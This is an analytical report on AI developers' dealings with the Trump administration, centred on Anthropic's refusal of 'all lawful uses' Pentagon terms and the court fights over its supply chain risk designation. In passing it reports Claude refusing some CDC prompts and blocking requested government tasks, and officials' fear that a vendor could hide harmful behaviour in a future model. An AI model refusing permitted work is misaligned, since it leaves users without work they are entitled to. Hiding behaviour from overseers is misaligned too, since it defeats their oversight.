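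Anthropic loosened its terms in June 2024 by writing exceptions into its contracts with selected government agencies. These let the agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence work, such as identifying covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on censorship, disinformation, malicious hacking, and the design or use of weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors on 4 November 2024, the day before the election. By then, Microsoft had supplied the armed forces for decades.

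Pressure from the second Trump administration cannot explain any of these changes. Meta's executives could see that Trump might win, but the Pentagon would have been just as large a customer under Kamala Harris. Commercial interest explains the changes well, though executives may also have believed that democracies should have better military AI than China. Both motives favour selling to the Pentagon, so the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

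Google acted later, and its timing looks more political. In 2018 it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools "violating internationally acceptable norms", according to DatacenterDynamics. It removed these promises on 4 February 2025, two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration, as Fortune (2025) also noted. In Google's *Responsible AI*, two senior executives attributed the change to global competition over AI and said democracies should lead. They still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

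But Google had been moving back towards military work for years. It made the 2018 promises after employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. A letter from Senator Markey's office objecting to the 2025 change cites a 2021 report that Google was already becoming more open to working with the Pentagon again. In 2022 Google won a share of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google therefore had a business reason to drop the promises well before Trump's return. His victory may have affected when it acted, because it could expect less criticism from Washington.

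On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to The Washington Times (2025). Trump had threatened Elon Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel in June, and Dario Amodei had reportedly called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the election, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*. Musk's xAI and Amodei's Anthropic still got the same maximum as Google and OpenAI, which is evidence against a simple trade in favours.

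### Software for a dollar

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their software to federal agencies for $1. Google then charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents, while Microsoft gave some agencies a free year of its Copilot assistant. Meta's models were already free to download.

These offers resemble the law firms' free legal work, but they make more commercial sense. An agency that trains its staff to use Claude or ChatGPT may well pay the full price later. The General Services Administration was also seeking discounts from Oracle, Adobe and other software suppliers under the same purchasing programme, so it was not singling out AI developers. The low prices probably earned some goodwill from officials, but a company would have had good reason to offer them under any president.

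### State and federal regulation

OpenAI came close to offering the White House a bargain in writing. In proposals dated 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, suggested that developers voluntarily work with federal officials on testing and share what they learned about risks, in return for relief from state AI laws. He counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override them. The document began with a quotation from Trump and praised his administration's approach. It also listed preventing governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens" as one of OpenAI's principles.

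OpenAI opposed state rules before it began praising Trump. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. But in August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Commercial interest or sincere belief therefore better explains its opposition to state rules, though politics better explains its flattering language about Trump.

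Google also asked the White House for a federal law that would override state AI laws. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. All three companies would save money under a single, lenient national standard, so they did not need political pressure to support one. Musk had backed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but in December 2025 xAI sued the state over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

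OpenAI later changed course. On 9 September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

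In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Nine months later OpenAI was encouraging states to pass more of them, which is fairly strong evidence that it was not simply following the administration. Lehane's explanation may be sincere, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons. The public had become more hostile to AI, and the rules he wanted would bind OpenAI's main competitors too.

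### Political spending

Besides their $25 million for the pro-Trump committee MAGA Inc., OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026). Both recipients are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future supports candidates of either party who favour light regulation and a national AI law that would override state laws. When the group launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with the views of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

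Leading the Future would promote Brockman's preferred AI policy under any president, while money for MAGA Inc. mainly helps Trump, so the gift to MAGA Inc. is better evidence that Brockman wanted Trump's favour. According to Gizmodo, Brockman has described his aim as making sure that AI benefits everyone. That aim explains why he would want influence over AI policy, which would give him an obvious reason to please the president.

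In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* said that the Brockmans had given as private citizens and that the company itself had donated nothing to super PACs or candidates. That distinction is accurate, but the Wall Street Journal had reported that Brockman and Lehane were both involved in starting Leading the Future, as Claypool notes. Tools for Humanity, another of Altman's companies, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million days before the inauguration. Musk also gave it $5 million. Meta spent $65 million on super PACs that oppose state lawmakers who want to regulate AI.

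Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence elections, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first as helping a group that backed congressional candidates. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money for public education could free other donors' money for campaigns. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the related super PAC network.

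Pressure from the administration does not explain these donations, which support stricter rules than it wanted. Sacks offered a commercial explanation, accusing Anthropic of seeking regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. Amodei replied that the company had supported an exemption in SB 53, California's 2025 AI transparency law, for businesses with annual revenue below $500 million. That exemption addresses much of the complaint about start-ups, but Anthropic may still expect to cope with strict rules better than other large developers would.

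The two networks spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

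Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's early spending on Trump produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. This is hard to establish, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order months before the companies gave to the inauguration, so the repeal may have happened without their donations.

Investment announcements are even weaker evidence of a concession. On 21 January 2025 Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. OpenAI had reportedly been discussing a project of that name with Microsoft since early 2024. At a White House dinner that September, Mark Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028, and was then recorded telling him that he hadn't been sure "what number you wanted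 to go with".

### Anthropic before the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic tried harder to please the administration in 2025 than its later reputation suggests. In June it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. The Washington Times reported that the company expected agencies to use them for strategic planning, operational support and intelligence analysis. Anthropic said the models refused fewer requests involving classified material than its ordinary ones. When it announced its Pentagon contract the next month, it emphasised that Claude was already running on classified military networks through Palantir, a defence software company.

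Anthropic had been seeking this business since the Biden administration, so pressure explains little of it. The company had a commercial interest in government customers, and it had long argued that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against authoritarian governments. Its later refusal to drop two limits on military use suggests that it believed this argument, though money may still have been important.

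Political pressure is easier to see in October. On October 14, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) described how much the company and the administration agreed on.

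Amodei endorsed Vice President JD Vance's recent remarks on AI and recalled a good conversation with Trump at an energy summit. He pointed out that Anthropic had praised the president's AI plan, joined a White House health pledge, and appointed former senior Trump officials to its advisory council. He also called the Pentagon the Department of War, the administration's new name for it, whereas Anthropic had called it the Department of Defense in July.

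He also denied that Claude had an unusual political bias, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The denial mattered commercially because in July Trump had ordered agencies to buy only AI models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described the statement as a response to Sacks's accusations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) emphasised Anthropic's resistance to them.

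There is evidence for both readings. The timing and tone suggest that Anthropic was trying to calm an angry official, but Amodei did not withdraw any policy. He defended Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws and its support for SB 53. He also said that filling China's data centres with American chips was a greater danger than state regulation, two months after Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell chips there. Anthropic had itself stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei said had significantly reduced its revenue in the short term. These positions look sincere because they hurt Anthropic commercially or politically.

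Anthropic gained little from its friendly tone. Semafor reported that Amodei was back in Washington in December, trying to repair relations. Within weeks, the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks was still criticising Amodei's regulatory proposals the following summer (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

### Safety frameworks and testing

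Most developers kept or expanded their published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Within about three weeks, Meta and Microsoft had published frameworks and xAI had published a draft, as all three had promised at an international summit in May 2024. Google announced an updated framework and its revised AI principles in the same post. The updated framework addressed the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control.

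Some of these commitments have weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones, although Lehane said in 2026 that OpenAI's framework still required it to slow or stop work it could not make safe. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that it made little sense to be the only developer bound by such a promise. Both changes reflected competition between developers more than demands from officials.

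Government testing of models before release also continued under Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with a federal institute in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute and renegotiated the agreements to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

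On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). Anthropic was still in litigation with the Pentagon when it signed. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the accord promised independent audits and stronger internal controls but left the companies to regulate themselves. The signatories later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

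Keeping these practices is weak evidence of the developers' independence, since the administration never asked them to stop testing and eventually wanted more of it. The administration's growing involvement has also raised doubts about the testers. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that staff at the federal testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published its voluntary testing framework by September, a month after completing it. A developer that thinks officials have treated its model unfairly therefore has no public standard to appeal to.

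### The developers compared

| Developer | Military work | Regulation | Political money since 2025 | Safety practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Dropped its general military ban in January 2024 | Sought relief from state laws in 2025; backed mandatory federal rules and state bills in 2026 | $50 million from its president and his wife | Framework kept but loosened; federal testing since 2024 |
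| Google | Dropped its weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025 | Asked for a federal law to override state ones | Gifts to the inauguration and ballroom | Framework expanded; federal testing agreement in 2026 |
| Meta | Opened Llama to the military in November 2024 | Opposed state regulation | $65 million to state super PACs | Framework published in 2025; signed the 2026 accord |
| Microsoft | Long-standing military supplier | Reportedly supported the ban on state laws | Gifts to the inauguration and ballroom | Framework published in 2025; federal testing agreement in 2026 |
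| xAI | Pentagon contract in July 2025 | Sued California over a disclosure law | $5 million from Musk to MAGA Inc. | Draft framework in 2025; federal testing agreement in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Made exceptions for intelligence work in June 2024; Pentagon contract in July 2025 | Supported state transparency laws and binding federal rules | $40 million to Public First Action; $1 million from Amodei to the related super PACs | Framework kept but loosened; federal testing since 2024 |

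The developers conceded less over AI than most of the universities and law firms that settled. No developer paid a fine over its AI policies or let a government monitor supervise its work. The Brockmans made the largest gift to Trump's side, $25 million to MAGA Inc. That was more than ABC or Paramount paid to settle Trump's lawsuits, but the Brockmans gave it as individuals, and no official had openly threatened them.

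The developers also had less federal money to lose than Columbia, which normally received $1.3 billion a year from the government. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on Anthropic over two years, that would have been about $100 million a year, or 1.4 per cent of the company's revenue at the rate Amodei reported in October 2025. Cancelling a contract was therefore a fairly weak threat against a fast-growing AI company, unless officials could also frighten away its private customers.

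## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and its exclusion from military supply

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, the administration threatened the company's business with private customers as well as its government contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He also issued two supply chain risk designations, which are formal findings that a supplier endangers government systems. They let the Pentagon exclude the supplier's products and bar contractors from using them in Pentagon work. A judge in San Francisco struck down the ban on doing any business with Anthropic and one of the designations. The other designation was still in force in late November 2026.

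### The two limits

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. Officials told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement, and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had worked under both limits for about two years, during which one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

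The two sides disagreed because the law permits uses of AI that Anthropic would not. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. A human analyst can study only a few such records, but an AI model could combine millions of them into profiles of ordinary citizens. Amodei told officials that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban fully autonomous systems. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be essential for defence, but objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

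Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 until early March. In a January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract and promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Six days later, Amodei wrote to Michael that Anthropic based its limits on what it knew about its models' failures and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

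Michael later cited two episodes as reasons for distrust. By his account, Anthropic's leaders offered at a meeting on 4 December to allow exceptions to a limit, but said officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. The other concerned the operation of 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude.

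### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. She says Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies, and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, from working with it.

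Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to orders for national defence. The Pentagon would have declared Claude essential and forced Anthropic to supply it without the limits. Hegseth never used the law, so it is unclear whether it goes that far. The two threats are hard to reconcile. A military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about an unreliable supplier, but an official who really expected sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying software.

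Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

Trump announced the punishment at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

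Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. It would also have barred Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from renting computing power to Anthropic.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo that Michael wrote on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designations the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of them, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

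### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI published part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes. After heavy criticism, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed, and in early March the two sides added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

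Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses in classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

| Developer | Uses allowed | Limits it says it kept, or reportedly kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions |
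| xAI | All lawful uses | None announced |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | A statement that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight; no veto over lawful operations |
| Anthropic | All lawful uses except two | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |

OpenAI's list of limits is longer than Anthropic's, but the limits are weaker. Its published clause on autonomous weapons, for example, applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so the Pentagon could not escape the limits by relaxing its own rules. That would protect against future rule changes, but not against officials interpreting the current rules loosely.

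OpenAI also said it would run its models on cloud servers, keep control of its own safety filters and involve security-cleared employees. In a message to his staff on 27 February, which soon leaked, Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater".

These arrangements weaken the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Officials said they feared that a supplier could interfere with its model during an operation. A company that controls the filters on a cloud service seems better placed to do that than Anthropic, which hands over a finished model and cannot reach it afterwards. The Pentagon probably cared less about this risk than about OpenAI's acceptance of the principle that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose.

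### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not set limits on military operations. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do. If Anthropic can forbid a lawful use, its unelected executives have a say in military decisions without being accountable to the public for the results. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court that the company was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

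Swingle also said that Claude might contain restrictions the government did not know about. This worry is reasonable, because developers train models to refuse some requests and nobody can fully predict when a model will refuse. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

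In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court.

This is a good argument for the Pentagon to buy AI from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. But it does little to justify Hegseth's order to contractors, since a boot maker's use of Claude for customer service gives Anthropic no influence over a military operation.

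### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. Anthropic could contest the designation under the older law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in an ordinary federal trial court, and it chose the one in San Francisco, where the company is based. Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review designations under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used.

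| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
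| First ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Request to suspend designation refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld two to one, 25 September |

The San Francisco case went to Judge Rita Lin, who had earlier stopped the administration from using funding cuts to force a settlement on the University of California. In March she blocked the section 3252 designation and both announcements. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if officials were worried about the chain of command (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

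The D.C. Circuit judges accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They thought it would be worse for courts to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during an active military conflict.

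### What counts as a supply chain risk

In August Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She thought Congress had written the law to stop hidden attacks, such as malicious code planted by a foreign supplier, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, and she found Anthropic different only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

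Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, interpreted the 2018 law much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, sets out the majority's reasoning. In the majority's reading, to "manipulate" a product means only to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function means only to decline to allow it, so a supplier can create a risk without any hostile motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

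Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and she thought it should cover the same kind of deceptive, subversive conduct. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to give in to the secretary or risk receiving the same label.

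Her warning is persuasive because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, any of these developers could qualify as a supply chain risk once the Pentagon objected to a refusal. The secretary must still find that excluding the company is necessary, but judges would give that finding considerable deference. However, the law's wording partly supports Katsas and Rao, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010.

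### Retaliation

The two courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety but disagreed about whether the company's speech had caused the punishment.

Lin found direct evidence in the government's documents. Michael had written that Anthropic became more of a risk when it began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". No official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

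The government said it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin replied that the government's own lawyers had undermined this argument by saying that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, signing would not have prevented the designation, so the refusal to sign could not fully explain it. Michael's "very close" email also suggested to her that officials could accept Anthropic's bargaining position and wanted to punish the company for its public criticism.

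The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. In their April order, the judges had already called the refusal the impetus for the Pentagon's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

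The order of events gives the majority some support. Amodei had campaigned for AI regulation for years while the Pentagon kept giving Anthropic work, and Hegseth's deadline was about the clause. But Lin was asking specifically about the company's public defence of its refusal. Michael's memo is strong evidence on that question because he listed the press statements among his reasons. Henderson's dissent addressed only the meaning of the 2018 law, so it does not help settle the disagreement.

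### Deference to the Pentagon

The government's security argument changed during the litigation. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's technical staff explained that a deployed model is a fixed file the company cannot reach, change or switch off. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version and decide whether to install it. Government lawyers then stopped relying on the risk of interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future version. Anthropic told the appeals court that this change alone made the designation unlawful, Law&Crime reports.

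Courts owe the government deference on security, but Lin still wanted a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found none. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on whether it trusted the company. At a hearing in July, she asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

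Katsas and Rao gave the Pentagon much more latitude. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing, saying that AI in three months would be totally different from today's, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklist in court arguments*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users requested. The majority wrote that balancing such risks is a job for the president and the secretary.

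The majority answered the technical evidence better than Michael did in his memo. A supplier with no access to today's model can still influence next year's, and testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour. But both points apply equally to OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon singled out Anthropic because it had lost trust in the company, partly over things Anthropic said in public.

### Milder measures

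Both laws allow a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The government had several such measures, and Lawfare argued that it doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor. Officials could have ended Anthropic's contracts, declined to renew them or told contractors on particular projects not to use Claude. In an extreme case, they could have tried to bar the company from federal work through the usual procedure, which gives the company a chance to respond.

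Lin found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered these options. Hegseth had signed a statement that milder measures were unavailable and sent six identical letters to congressional committees, none of which discussed any alternative. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

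The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break". Many contractors had built Claude into their products, and the court's majority thought that examining every use would bring delay, expense and uncertainty. That is a real difficulty, because ending Anthropic's own contracts would not remove Claude from other companies' software. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which would have given it time to examine the most important uses.

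The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, particularly because the company could have quickly corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude. The D.C. Circuit said the need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. It added that Anthropic could no longer show any harm from the delay, because the Pentagon had sent it the supporting documents on 19 March, considered its reply and declined to change the decision on 3 June.

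### Why the law firms did better

Four trial judges accepted the law firms' retaliation claims, while Anthropic won on that claim in one court and lost in another. The firms had stronger evidence of motive. In his orders, Trump cited their clients, cases and former colleagues as his reasons, and none of the firms had turned down a government request beforehand. Anthropic was criticising the government, but it had also refused a contract term, which gave the government a business reason to act.

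The Pentagon also had a more plausible security argument against Anthropic than the administration had against the law firms. Claude was running inside classified systems, while most of the firms' work for clients didn't involve classified information.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic was the measure most like the law-firm orders. It threatened Anthropic's customers over unrelated business, much as Trump's orders threatened contractors that used the firms he had targeted. Before Judge Lin in San Francisco, the government conceded that no statute authorised the ban and did not try to defend it. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law, so it judged a less extreme sanction than Lin did.

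The firms' advantage may also be temporary. Trial judges have ruled for the targets in all five cases, but the D.C. Circuit has decided only Anthropic's. Rao, who voted against Anthropic, is also on the panel that heard the firms' appeal. One of those firms, WilmerHale, represents Anthropic (Anthropic, *Brief of Petitioner*, 2026).

### Customers and shareholders

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the ban. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

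The government later said the designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Its lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a military system under an ordinary licence. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley, lists these assurances, which covered only the section 3252 designation. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at another firm, Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor unsure what a ban covers may find it simplest to drop the supplier.

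Even so, Anthropic grew quickly. By April its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time, raising about $81 billion at $83 a share in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, up from $380 billion in a private funding round in February, less than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. The shares briefly fell below the offer price but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December.

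In the San Francisco case, the government had cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the measures did little harm. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic reached this valuation while it was shut out of new Pentagon work. The company could therefore survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. Nobody knows whether it could have survived Hegseth's wider ban, which would have forced its cloud suppliers to choose between Anthropic and the military.

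### Support from competitors and trade bodies

Several competitors helped Anthropic or spoke up for it, unlike the law firms that approached Paul Weiss's clients in 2025. OpenAI took the Pentagon's business but said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Microsoft filed a brief in San Francisco supporting Anthropic. So did 38 AI workers, who warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about how people might misuse the technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed another brief in Washington.

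Four technology trade associations, whose members include some of Anthropic's largest competitors and investors, also supported the company in both courts. They told Lin that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In the appeals court, former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians joined the Industry Trade Associations (2026) in supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket.

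The competitors had good reasons of their own to help, since a government that can designate one American supplier over a contract dispute can do the same to others. Signing a brief also meant giving up much less than turning down a Pentagon contract would have. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused the clause, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

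### Talks and further review

The government kept working with Anthropic while defending the designations. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Mythos, a powerful new model, available for defensive cybersecurity work. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, the press reported that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while Hegseth was trying to remove the company's products.

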